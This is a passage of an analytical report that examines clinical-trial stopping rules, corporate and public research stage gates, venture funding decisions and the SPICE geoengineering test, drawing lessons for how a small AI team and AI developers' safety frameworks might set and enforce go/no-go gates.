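The rule is simple enough that we can calculate how often it goes wrong. If each patient has a chance q of serious harm, the chance that the trial moves up is

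(1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)⁵

The first part covers three unharmed patients, and the second covers one harmed patient followed by three unharmed ones.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance that the first three are all unharmed | Chance that the trial goes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 73% | 91% |
| 30% | 34% | 49% |
| 50% | 13% | 17% |

Cancer trials often treat 30% as the highest acceptable rate of serious harm, and at that rate the rule lets the trial move to a higher dose about half the time. If a dose seriously harms half of all patients, the rule still lets the trial go higher about one time in six. Three patients are too few to reveal much. A dose that harms 63% of patients would still harm none of the first three one time in twenty.

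This weak test protects patients mostly because a drug has to pass it several times. Suppose four doses would seriously harm 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of patients. The trial has a 64% chance of reaching the third dose, a 32% chance of reaching the fourth and a 5% chance of going beyond it. If the doctors jumped straight from the lowest dose to the highest, the chance of exposing patients to the highest would be 91% instead of 32%. For an AI team that might want to go from a model that asks permission at every step to one that works alone for days, the size of the jump may matter as much as the strictness of the test before it.

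The rule rarely detects uncommon harms. Drug developers can accept this because hundreds and then thousands of patients take the drug in later phases before it goes on sale. An AI team that releases a model to the public after three trial runs without incident has no later phases in which to find such harms. If the model causes serious harm in one use out of a hundred, there will be about a thousand cases in the first hundred thousand uses.

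The method also relies on harm rising steadily with the dose. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* found this assumption in most of the cancer trials it reviewed. Harm doesn't always rise steadily with an AI system's capability, because a new tool such as a command line can make new kinds of harm possible.

Statisticians have long wanted to replace the 3+3 design, and *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* reports an "overwhelming consensus" among them that better methods exist. One complaint, explained in *The Future Glioblastoma Clinical Trials Landscape*, is that doses rise so slowly that many patients get too little of the drug to benefit. The main alternative is the continual reassessment method, which fits a curve to all the results so far and gives the next patients the dose whose estimated rate of harm is closest to the target. Other designs accept a range around the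 target, so with a target of 30%, for example, doctors might stay at a dose while its rate of harm seems to be between 25% and 35%.

These designs have spread slowly. The continual reassessment method dates from 1990, but according to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, only 1.6% of Phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006 used any design based on a statistical model. The share was 5.4% for 2008 to 2014. In 2020–2022, the 3+3 design still accounted for 74% of Phase I cancer trials, down from 88% in an earlier review. Doctors seem to value a rule they can apply without a statistician, and a team of eight may well value one too.

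### Looking at the results before the end

Later trials usually compare a new treatment with an existing one or a placebo, and they can run for years. An interim analysis is a look at the results before the planned end. Each extra look makes it more likely that an impressive result will appear by chance. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test it once at the usual 5% standard, they will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. If they apply the same standard at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they see an effect, they will be wrong about 14% of the time, and with ten looks about 19%. Five separate trials would produce at least one false finding 23% of the time. The rate is lower for five looks at one trial because those looks share many of the same patients.

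Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reported that most cancer trials had no predetermined stopping rule, although researchers often analyzed the results every few months. The remedy was to require stronger evidence at every analysis. With up to ten analyses, a trial should stop only if the difference was significant at the 1% level. An AI team would make the same mistake if it compared two training methods every day of a long run and declared a winner on the first day one looked better.

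The O'Brien-Fleming method requires very strong evidence early and relaxes the standard as results accumulate. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* works through an example with three looks at the data. The p-value in the table is the chance of a result at least this good if the treatment does nothing.

| Share of results collected | p-value needed to stop | Chance of stopping here if the treatment does nothing | Chance of stopping here if it works as well as hoped |
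|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 6% |
| Two thirds | 0.0071 | 0.7% | 53% |
| All | 0.0225 | 1.8% | 31% |

The three chances of a false alarm add up to 2.5%, the same as in a trial with a single one-sided test at the end. For this protection, the researchers have to plan for only 1.6% more patients. If the treatment works as well as they hope, they will need about 20% fewer patients on average, since the trial will often stop at the second look.

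Some trials use a simpler standard. The protocol of a stroke trial, *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, suggests considering a halt only for a difference of at least three standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 0.3% of the time. This threshold is so strict that the number of interim analyses hardly matters, and the trial needed no fixed schedule for them.

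Statisticians can base a futility rule on conditional power, which is the probability of a statistically significant result at the end of the trial, given the results so far. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives 10–15% as a typical threshold for stopping. Conditional power depends on what the researchers assume about future patients, for example that the current trend will continue or that the treatment works as well as they expected when they designed the trial.

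The eight-person team would face the same choice. Suppose its rule requires four wins in five pilots, and it has one win and one loss after two. It needs to win the remaining three. If it assumes it will keep winning half its pilots, its chance of passing is 12.5%, which is low enough to stop. If it still assumes its method scales and wins 80% of the time, its chance is 51%.

The gap was just as wide in real trials. Walter and colleagues calculated conditional power for 25 trials that had stopped for futility. If the current trend continued, it was below 15% in 23 of them, but under the original assumption it was below 15% in only eight and above 50% in six. A futility rule therefore needs to specify the assumption, or an optimistic team will pick the one that lets it continue.

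### The monitoring committee

In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the interim results. *Monitoring Committees* describes an early source of the idea, the Greenberg Report, which recommended a board of senior scientists who knew the field but contributed no data to the study. It also recommended that every large cooperative study have a way to stop early. The committee usually compares the groups in confidence, so the researchers don't know which treatment is ahead. This secrecy may be as valuable as the committee's independence, because researchers can't overreact to an early win they haven't seen.

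One example is a Dutch trial of drug treatment around surgery for bowel cancer. According to its protocol, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the committee consists of a surgeon, a cancer doctor and a statistician, all independent of the sponsor. It reviews the results after 80, 160 and 240 patients. The trial ends after the first review if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if major complications are at least 20% more common in that group. The committee advises the trial's steering committee, which makes the final decision but has to inform the ethics committee whenever it rejects the advice.

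Researchers often make futility rules non-binding. *Pressure RElieving Support SUrfaces*, the protocol for a trial of hospital mattresses, does this so that the committee can overrule the boundary. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, explains with another example that ignoring such a rule doesn't increase the risk of a false positive. The researchers calculate that risk as though the futility rule didn't exist. An AI team could also make its futility rule non-binding, but a safety rule has to be binding to serve its purpose.

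### Phase III trials without a positive Phase II

The FDA figures given earlier imply that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering Phase I get past Phase III. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, a 2018 analysis, puts a cancer drug's chance of getting from Phase I to approval at 3.4%, or 11.4% counting only the main disease each drug was meant for. It also reports that researchers completed 91% of Phase I trials, 81% of Phase II trials and 85% of Phase III trials. Many drugs therefore drop out between trials, when someone decides whether to pay for the next one.

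Despite the high failure rate, some drugs move to Phase III without having passed Phase II. Moyer, Mellett and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Impact of Bypassing or Overriding Phase 2 Trials*, checked 113 Phase III trials in ten neurological diseases, all completed between 2011 and 2021. They found that 46% of the trials did not follow a positive Phase II trial. Researchers had skipped the Phase II test of effectiveness in 31% of cases and gone ahead despite a negative result in 15%. Moyer's 2023 thesis behind this paper, *The Prevalence and Impact of Bypassing Phase 2 Trials*, found that 17% had no matching Phase II trial of any kind.

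Trials without a positive Phase II result succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 57% for trials with one. This gap may only reflect differences between diseases. Alzheimer's trials almost always failed, and 63% of them lacked a positive Phase II result, while trials in relapsing multiple sclerosis nearly always succeeded, and only 6% of them lacked one. When Moyer and colleagues left out diseases in which almost all trials had the same outcome, both groups succeeded 61% of the time. The study therefore did not show that skipping the gate caused failures, but fewer than 50 trials remained in this comparison, so it could have missed a real difference.

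The figures for cancer are similar. In an earlier study that Moyer describes, 47% of Phase III cancer trials lacked positive Phase II evidence. *Moral inefficiencies in drug development* (Kimmelman, 2024) puts the share that skipped Phase II at 25%. Trials without this support had worse results on average, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers used a loose definition of a matching Phase II trial.

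Many of these decisions broke no rule. The FDA proposed the phases in 1963, but developers have always had some freedom in how they use them. Moyer lists reasons for skipping Phase II, such as saving time while a patent lasts or already knowing the right dose from another disease. In Alzheimer's disease, a short trial may have no reliable way to measure whether the drug helps. *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* also accepts that Phase II may be unnecessary when researchers already understand a drug's safety and dose. Having so many reasonable exceptions also makes it easy for developers to skip Phase II without a good reason.

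*Association of Industry and Academic Sponsorship With Negative Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Addeo, Weiss and Gyawali, 2019) examines 67 failed Phase III cancer trials. The study found no earlier Phase II trial for 28 of them, and a negative one for another eight. Companies sponsored five of those eight, and four of the five involved a drug that a small company had sold or licensed. Addeo and colleagues suggest that buyers may want to recover their investment, and that small companies may earn a payment when a drug enters Phase III. Four cases can't establish either explanation. The study also has no successful trials for comparison, so it can't show that failed trials were more likely than successful ones to have skipped the Phase II gate.

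University researchers ran the other three trials. In two of them, a drug had failed overall in Phase II, but the researchers believed it would work in patients with a particular biological marker. An AI team could easily reason the same way if its method failed in most of its pilots but did well on mathematics problems. The success on mathematics could be real, but it is a new claim that the team chose after seeing the results, so it needs a new pilot before it can justify a larger run.

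Passing Phase II is also weaker evidence that a drug works than it may seem. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* reviewed 59 early studies of 26 drugs meant to protect the brain after a stroke. In 22 of the studies the drug appeared to work, but Phase III did not confirm any of these results. The other 37 had correctly found no benefit. An AI team that treats passing its first gate as proof could likewise find that later tests don't confirm its early result.

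### Pilot trials that miss their targets

Large trials sometimes begin with an internal pilot, in which researchers check with the first patients whether the whole trial is practical. They set progression criteria beforehand, such as how many people must join in the first year. These criteria resemble a self-set rule more closely than the phases do, because the researchers usually propose them and agree them with the funder.

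*Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) recommends a traffic-light system in which green means go, amber means amend the plan and red means stop. One of its examples is By-Band-Sleeve, a British trial of surgery for severe obesity. The researchers expected 60% of referred patients to be eligible and 30% of those to join, rising to 50% after 18 months. In the pilot, 74% were eligible but fewer than expected joined. The researchers lowered the expected share joining to 20%, rising to 45% at new hospitals, and the main trial got a green light.

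That may have been a sensible decision, because if fewer patients join, the trial takes longer and costs more, but its result is no less reliable. The same reasoning would not apply to an AI team that lowered its target for a test of dangerous behavior.

Rosala-Hallas, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *A review of current practice in the design and assessment*, reviewed 57 publicly funded UK trials with internal pilots. Thirty-three met their criteria and continued, and 14 continued despite missing them. The records were unclear for nine, and one decision was still pending. None of the 57 had been stopped. Another 17 trials were eligible but not included, mostly because the researchers or their institutions had not given permission. Of these, 13 had passed and four had received more time.

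Of the 14 trials that missed their criteria, five had a second review at which the researchers and the funder agreed on new criteria. Others continued with a recovery plan or closer monitoring, and the records list no action for four. None of the trials had a second review planned in its protocol, and none gave a reason for its choice of criteria. In 37% of the 57 trials, the latest protocol didn't state the criteria.

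Rosala-Hallas and colleagues find it reassuring that the trials continued, because researchers tend to use an internal pilot when they already expect the main trial to work and a separate pilot when they are less certain. In one group of 89 separate pilots, reviewers judged 20 trials not feasible. But the default is also different. Researchers have to apply for more money after a separate pilot, while an internal pilot runs straight into a trial that already has its funding, staff and hospitals, so somebody has to intervene to stop it. An AI team that has already reserved the computing power for its large run is in the same position as researchers running an internal pilot.

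Missing a target can also be bad luck, so *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* warns against strict thresholds. *CognIFied*, the protocol for a pilot trial of cognitive training in Nigeria, uses traffic-light criteria instead. Recruitment is rated green at 60% or above, amber from 40% to 59%, and red below 40%. If the researchers approach 20 people and the true recruitment rate is exactly 60%, they have a 40% chance of missing green but only a 2% chance of a red rating.

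An amber zone therefore protects good projects from bad luck. But it can also mean that no project ever fails, as seems to have happened with the second reviews and recovery plans in the UK. An amber zone needs a limit set in advance, as do extra runs after a near miss.

Many trials still do not set clear criteria for progression. Herbert, Julious and Goodacre (2019), in *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot*, found that 72% of 134 publicly funded UK trials planned an internal pilot. Researchers seem to be less careful with separate pilots. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* cites a review in which fewer than 20% of the pilot protocols published between 2013 and 2017 reported clear progression criteria.

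### When results cross a stopping boundary

Nobody appears to have counted how often committees continue a trial after its results cross a stopping boundary, and such a count would be difficult. In *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, Stevely, Dimairo and colleagues (2015) reviewed 68 trials with planned interim analyses. Only three reported an unplanned departure from the design, but the reviewers couldn't check this in 60% of the trials because they had no access to the protocols and later changes. About a third did not disclose their stopping criteria.

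Trials that stopped without a rule are easier to find. Walter and colleagues cite a survey of 894 trials, 46 of which ended early for benefit or futility. In 37 of those 46, the decision was not based on a formal interim analysis or stopping rule. They also examined 52 trials that had stopped for futility and found that 58% had not specified a criterion in advance. Trials can also continue too long. In a simulation they describe, a single futility check could have stopped 10 of 33 UK trials that instead continued to a negative result.

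A committee can have good reasons to continue a trial that has met its criterion for stopping. In the CHARM trials of a heart drug, deaths were 24% lower with the drug at the fourth interim analysis, enough to meet the criterion. The committee let the trials continue, and the difference had shrunk to 9% by the end, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials. Stopping early would have left doctors with an exaggerated idea of the benefit.

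*Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes the other case, a trial of hormone therapy in which the risk of blood clots crossed a stopping boundary for harm. The board advised the researchers to warn all the participants, change the protocol to reduce the risk and publish the figures on clots, but it did not recommend ending the trial. The board had also worried about an early trend against the therapy on another outcome, but that trend later disappeared.

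These decisions were defensible partly because of who made them. The CHARM committee turned down an early success, and the hormone board had nothing to gain from the therapy. If an AI team found its model had crossed a safety boundary and decided to warn its users and carry on, the same decision would deserve much less trust. Participants in the hormone trial could also leave after hearing the warning, an option usually not open to people a released model might harm.

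Committees and researchers sometimes stop trials when the results are bad. *A systematic review of randomised controlled trials* covers 43 heart and circulation trials with planned interim analyses. Of these, 14 stopped early because the treatment was working, nine over safety and five because a benefit looked unlikely. All 43 were published, and journals may favor trials with dramatic endings. *Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States* covers 8,687 cancer trials in a public registry, including many without formal stopping rules. Researchers ended 23% of them early. Trouble recruiting patients was the most common specific reason, accounting for about a third of these endings, while toxicity accounted for 4.6%, or roughly one in a hundred of all the trials.

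### What it costs to stop on early good news

Researchers who stop a trial because a treatment is working act much like an AI team that ends its pilots after an early win. Stopping early is risky because results fluctuate and a stopping rule tends to catch them at a "random high", as *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* explains. That paper set out the plan for a large comparison, which Dirk Bassler and colleagues published in 2010. On average, trials stopped early for benefit overstate that benefit by about 30%, according to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*.

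Even a good stopping rule can lead to exaggerated results, as the O'Brien-Fleming example shows. Suppose the treatment works exactly as well as the researchers hoped. At the first look, the results can cross the boundary only if they overstate the true effect by at least 84%, which happens in about 6% of such trials. At the second look, results that slightly understate the effect can also cross the boundary, so the exaggeration is usually smaller.

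Not everyone thinks the problem is serious. *Equipoise lost in pancreatic cancer* cites an analysis of 18 US cancer trials that had stopped early after positive results. In 17 of them, the effect at the final analysis was about the same or only modestly smaller. Large publicly funded research groups ran those trials. If the trials stopped after collecting most of their results, we would expect a small correction. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, warns most strongly against unplanned looks at the results after very few patients have had the outcome under study. A small AI team checking its first pilots is much closer to that situation than to the 18 cancer trials.

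If the treatment works, waiting also keeps it from patients in the comparison group for longer. An AI team can make a similar argument against waiting when its system would help people, but its pilots are much quicker to repeat than a trial.

### What makes a trial gate bind

Trials don't always have both a written rule and someone outside the trial to enforce it. The UK pilots had progression criteria, but the researchers and the funder could agree to replace them. A trial of treatments for resistant tuberculosis had no formal stopping rules, but according to *Bedaquiline, pretomanid and linezolid*, an independent committee could recommend stopping at its discretion, and regulators and ethics committees had approved the plan. The committee advised continuing after every review, so we don't know how it would have handled serious harm.

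Four things outside the rule help hold drug developers to it. The regulator is the most powerful, because a company can't sell a drug without its approval. Companies therefore have a reason to produce results that a skeptical reader will accept. But regulators still allowed the many Phase III trials that had no positive Phase II result before them. They may also become less strict at the first gate. Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a US body that supports the FDA's work, proposes a notification pathway for Phase I trials, which would presumably let some trials start with less review.

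An ethics board has to approve the trial before any patient joins. It can refuse a trial that exposes patients to unjustified risk, and Addeo and colleagues want boards to refuse more often when Phase II has failed. A public trial registry doesn't block trials, but its entries let Moyer and colleagues discover how often researchers had skipped a phase. Entries are more useful when they disclose more, and for half of the 52 futility trials, Walter and colleagues found no protocol or registry entry. The sponsor and the doctors may also be liable if they injure a patient, and a broken protocol would be damaging evidence against them.

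Some trials also make stopping the default. A Phase II/III trial combines both phases, with a go/no-go decision between them. *Accrual Suspensions in Seamless Phase II/III Trials* reviewed 22 of these in cancer, and 13 had a planned pause in recruitment until the Phase II results were ready. In most of those 13, the transition took 3 to 20 months longer than planned. A team that adopts this kind of gate will probably lose time even when its project passes.

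A small AI team usually has no regulator that must approve its next training run, no ethics board and no public register of its plans. It may be liable for harm, but a stranger who loses money to a criminal using its model would struggle to trace the loss to the team. The team can copy the easier parts of the clinical trial system on its own. It can give a dated copy of its rule to someone outside the team and ask that person to look at the results first. It can also wait to reserve computing power for the next stage until it has decided whether to proceed.

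A small AI team would find it harder to copy how trials assign power over the decision. In *Multicentre, prospective, randomised, open-label, blinded end point trial*, the protocol for a UK heart trial, the public funder appoints both the monitoring committee and the steering committee it advises. An AI team that picks its own monitor can replace that person after an unwelcome answer, unless an investor or a provider of computing power has agreed to act only with that monitor's approval.

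## Stage gates in companies and publicly funded research

Large companies, like clinical trials, have gatekeepers who control the money but don't run the project, an arrangement a small AI team would struggle to copy. Bad projects can still get past these gatekeepers. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied how Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, divided its resources among innovation projects. They found that projects could escalate through a stage-gate process meant to keep early commitments small, and saw the same patterns in data from a second company.

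### How projects got past the gates at Sony Ericsson

Each project had a business case, the forecast that justified spending money on it. Early uncertainty made it hard for managers to show that a business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing the product, which discouraged them from updating the forecast. When someone did lower a forecast, the project attracted more attention within the company, and this seemed to make cancellation less likely.

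An AI team can avoid part of the early problem by running a cheap second pilot to check whether its method works. The payoff and the possible harm are much harder to check, because nobody can test what customers will pay for a model that doesn't exist yet, or what criminals will do with it. Estimates of either may pass an early gate only because nobody had evidence against them.

The later problem, in which people focus on finishing the work and stop asking whether it is still worth finishing, seems the most likely to recur in an AI team. Suppose the eight people have won two pilots, which puts their chance of success at 64%, and have spent 1 of the 5 that their large run costs without learning anything new from it. A rival then gives away a similar model, which halves the payoff from 10 to 5. Finishing the run would cost another 4 for a 64% chance of 5, which is worth 3.2, so the team should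 stop. If nobody updates the payoff, that chance will still appear to be worth 6.4, and finishing will look worthwhile.

If the same news arrives when only 3 is left to spend, finishing is worth 0.2. Being close to completion can be a good reason to finish, but the team can't know whether it is without redoing the calculation.

The finding about attention is harder to apply to a small team. In a large company, a bad forecast may prompt senior managers who had ignored the project to try to rescue it, but a team with one project already gives it full attention. An investor could have a similar effect by responding to bad news with an offer of more money or expert help. Accepting may be sensible if the help would fix the fault, but the decision should also account for the cost of the help.

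A case study like this can show how a project gets past several gates in a row, but not how often that happens. Finding the pattern in a second company makes it less likely that Sony Ericsson was unusual, but two companies are far too few to estimate a rate. We also don't know what these companies would have done without gates, and they might have continued even more bad projects.

### Companies that do drop projects

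*Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) uses a large European survey to compare companies that dropped innovation projects during development with companies that did not. Those that dropped projects tended to make funding decisions in sequence, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward people for stopping projects efficiently. They also ran more projects, and more varied ones, which probably made it easier to move people and money elsewhere.

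Some of the last difference could arise because companies with more projects have more chances to drop one. If each project has a 10% chance of being dropped, a company with ten projects has a 65% chance of dropping at least one. The survey also can't show that portfolio managers or rewards cause companies to stop more projects, since companies that already stop projects readily may be more inclined to hire such managers.

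Still, a reward for stopping could cancel out the private benefit of 1.5 that makes the manager in the decision model continue too readily. If an investor promises the team something worth 1.5 for stopping, such as several months' pay to develop another idea, the manager will require a 50% chance of success before continuing, as the owner does. With a reward of 3, the manager would require a 65% chance and end projects that deserve to continue.

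A second idea could also make stopping attractive, without a reward. At a 40% chance of success, the manager expects to gain only 0.5 from continuing, so any alternative worth more than that would be enough. A team of eight can't run a portfolio like a large company's, but one person could keep working on another idea.

Running several projects also has drawbacks, and a small team that starts three and never drops one may do all three badly. An earlier study, *Resource allocation flexibility for innovation performance* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2011), found that companies benefited more from running many projects when commercial uncertainty was higher and when they were more selective in the later stages.

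Dropping more projects is not always better, either. *Get fat fast* examines whether stage gates lead companies to discard projects that would have succeeded, particularly when people underestimate the workload at the start, as AI researchers often do. If a gate requires results within a month and the team spends three weeks fixing its software, a missed deadline is weak evidence against the method.

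### A public funder that rarely says stop

A small team has no senior managers above it, but whoever funds its work could act as gatekeeper. ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research, has tried this on hundreds of projects. Its awards average $2.3 million, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Before work starts, the research team and an ARPA-E program director agree on technical milestones. They review progress at least quarterly, and the director can change the milestones, budget or schedule. The law requires program directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies.

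The director rates a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed significant go/no-go milestones and may not be able to recover. About 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter, but ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early (about 6%). A missed go/no-go milestone therefore usually did not end the project. The ratings do seem to have influenced the decision, since 22 of the 25 projects that ended early were red at the end.

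| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

ARPA-E has no fixed rule that ends a project after, for example, two red quarters in a row. The National Academies defend this because the ratings leave out context, such as a lead researcher's illness delaying a technically sound project. Two-thirds of red quarters led to another red quarter, so by a rough estimate, a two-quarter rule would have ended about a quarter of all projects, at least four times as many as ARPA-E did. If red projects always had the same chance of improving, about a third of those the rule ended would otherwise have moved out of red the next quarter.

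A futility rule could end too many good projects, but a researcher's illness would not excuse failing a safety rule.

Milestones changed often. At least 45% of projects had one added or deleted, and the share with any change is probably higher because the database did not separately record changes to targets or due dates. If a team met its milestones comfortably, the director might make later ones harder. A team revising its own milestones after an early win may be less willing to make them harder.

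On average, directors extended projects by half a year and added $200,000 to their budgets. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, report that directors were more likely to expand budgets and schedules than to cut them, but that projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Directors rarely responded to poor performance by stopping a project.

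Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with reduced budgets or shortened schedules were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. Directors may have been good at finding weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted the research. These accounts of ARPA-E are not independent, because Goldstein and Kearney analyzed the agency's data for the National Academies, and all four people who wrote the 2018 paper took part in that assessment.

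The agency's records are also relevant to the advice to bring in a new decision maker. Program directors usually serve for three years, and 70% of projects had at least one change of director. After adjusting for the type of organization and the initial size and length of the award, Goldstein and Kearney found no relationship between changing directors and ending a project early. In the experiments, by contrast, newcomers stopped more readily. But only 25 projects ended early, so the analysis could easily have missed a difference. New directors also join an agency whose culture encourages tolerance of failure.

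ATP, an older US program that funded company research, ended a larger share of its projects early, 77 of 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004. Only about 11 of those 77 (14%) ended for lack of technical progress, while more than half ended because of changes at the companies or in their markets. The number of projects a gatekeeper stops can therefore be a misleading measure of how strictly it judges the research.

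There is a serious argument for leaving researchers alone. Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who can change their research direction freely, published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose government grants set out their aims in advance. Strict milestones might similarly push an AI team toward predictable work that is unlikely to fail. But counting high-impact papers doesn't measure harm to outsiders, so the argument applies only to futility rules.

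### Investors who pay in rounds

ARPA-E sets aside the money for a whole project at the start, while venture capitalists pay in rounds, so their funding stops by default unless they approve another round. If that default were enough, venture capitalists should be good at stopping.

*Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) studied US venture capital investments made between 1989 and 2004. Investors became less likely to abandon a company as they took part in more funding rounds, even though expected returns appeared to be falling. If they were using each round to learn whether the company would succeed, they should have abandoned more investments as the prospects worsened.

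Guler also found that politics within the firm could affect how investors made these decisions, as could pressure from co-investors and from the people whose money the firm managed. Committees and co-investors can therefore add new pressures, even though they are supposed to correct one person's bias. *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*, by Devigne, Manigart and Wright, describes "pay-to-play" clauses in some contracts, under which an investor who doesn't contribute to the next round can lose rights or much of its share. Investors may also fear that others will stop offering them deals if they abandon a struggling company.

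An AI team should therefore be careful about treating a second investment from the same investors as evidence that its method works. They may believe in the method, or they may be protecting their shares and reputation.

Devigne and colleagues repeated Guler's analysis on 684 European technology companies and again found that investors were reluctant to stop funding companies. Among investors from the company's own country, the chance of a successful sale or stock market listing fell over successive rounds, and so did the rate at which they stopped funding. They found no such pattern among foreign investors.

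When one investor left a company and another stayed, the investment ended badly 50% of the time if the remaining investor was domestic, compared with 36% if it was based abroad and 30% if it was a local branch of a foreign firm. The branches were typically about as close to their companies as domestic investors were, so distance alone can't explain the result. Devigne and colleagues suggest that the branches did better because their investment committees included head-office executives, who were less attached to local founders.

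That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The groups differed in how the chance of success changed over rounds, but not significantly in how their rate of stopping changed. Foreign investors may have been better at dropping bad companies, or they may have chosen companies whose prospects were more likely to improve. The results were similar when the analysis included only investors who had joined in the first round, which makes it less likely that foreign investors simply preferred more mature companies.

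Guler, in *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, found that venture capital firms differed in how well they ended failing investments but not in how well they managed successful ones. Firms with more experience and fewer spare resources were better at stopping. The finding about spare resources resembles the drug records, in which small companies with a lot of cash were the most likely to continue. If an AI team can choose among investors, a firm with a huge new fund and little experience may be the worst gatekeeper.

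### A balloon test that passed its safety check

ARPA-E and venture capitalists mainly ask whether a project will succeed. In 2011, British research funders used a stage gate on SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project that worried people partly because it might succeed. SPICE studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. To test a possible delivery system, the researchers wanted to spray a small amount of water from a hose held one kilometer up by a tethered balloon. They had to pass the gate to get money for this test.

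The stage-gate panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and a civil society representative. Phil Macnaghten, the geographer who chaired it, lists its verdicts on five criteria in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (2023).

| What the researchers had to show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The test was safe, and its main risks were identified, managed and acceptable | Passed |
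| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| They could communicate the project's nature and purpose clearly | Passed, pending more work |
| They had described possible future uses and effects, and had a way to review them as new information emerged | Passed, pending more work |
| They had ways to understand what the public and other interested groups thought about those uses and effects | Passed, pending more work |

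The panel met in June 2011. In September, the researchers announced that they would carry out the test within a few months. The University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly* reports that a heated media debate followed, and that 50 campaign groups signed a letter demanding cancellation. The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, consulted Macnaghten and postponed the test so that the researchers could do the extra work. In May 2012, the project team cancelled the balloon test.

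The gate's three unfinished criteria gave the funder a reason to postpone the test. Without them, the funder could have cited little except public pressure, because the test had already passed an ethical review and its physical risk was negligible. But the gate did not stop the researchers from announcing a launch before meeting the criteria. A conditional pass is easy to treat as a full pass, especially if nobody withholds the money or equipment until the conditions are met.

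How much the opposition contributed to the delay depends on the order of events. In Durham's account, the letter came before the postponement, which suggests that the campaign pushed the funder to enforce conditions it already had. Stelzer (2020), in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment*, says the petition came afterward and resulted from the additional public engagement. In that case, the gate explains more of the delay and may have helped create the opposition.

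Neither account fully explains why a postponement became a cancellation. Stelzer reports that the decision came after a scientist involved in the project co-authored a patent application for similar technology. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, writes that the researchers called off the test themselves, citing concerns about intellectual property and the governance of geoengineering. Durham credits the framework behind the gate and doesn't mention the patent. The university wrote its account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, and Macnaghten, who worked there, had helped develop the framework.

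Most likely, the gate made a delay possible, the opposition made it harder to go ahead, and the patent dispute helped turn the delay into a cancellation. A single case is not enough to tell what would have happened without any one of these. The patent did expose a gap in the gate, because none of the five criteria covered who stood to profit. An AI team could easily add a criterion for this to its own safety rule.

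SPICE also illustrates a problem with basing a team's safety rule only on the direct harm of the next step. Other geoengineering researchers have proposed thresholds below which small experiments could go ahead without special oversight. The balloon test would have passed, since everyone agreed that spraying the water was harmless, but critics worried about where the research could lead. Stilgoe quotes a SPICE scientist who thought a "bright line" would undermine the project's efforts to consider distant consequences, such as becoming locked into a technology.

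An AI team could face the same choice with a small experiment that teaches a model to find software flaws on an isolated computer. The experiment itself might harm nobody, but its success could make it easier to build a much more dangerous model.

Requiring researchers to account for the distant consequences of every small experiment can also slow research. Stelzer thinks the cancellation delayed later field tests, and doubts how much control the wider public should have over research at such an early stage. He would rely more on experts to assess the ethical and social effects. But some experts also criticized the test. David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher, thought it was misguided because it addressed the cost of delivering particles, which was already low, and left the important questions about environmental risk and political control unanswered. An AI team could apply Keith's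 objection at any gate by asking which decision the next experiment would help it make.

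## What AI developers did when they reached their own limits

The SPICE researchers had to satisfy a panel that answered to their funder. Large AI developers mostly write their own gates in safety frameworks, decide for themselves whether a model has passed, and can rewrite the gates later. Self-set rules of this kind did little to change executives' decisions under experimental conditions. In 2026, some developers reached limits they had set, and what they did gives some idea of whether such rules work better in practice.

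### A safety framework as a gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all five parts of a gate. The stage is the next step in developing or releasing a model. The evidence is a set of tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The go/no-go rule sets two thresholds in each area. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

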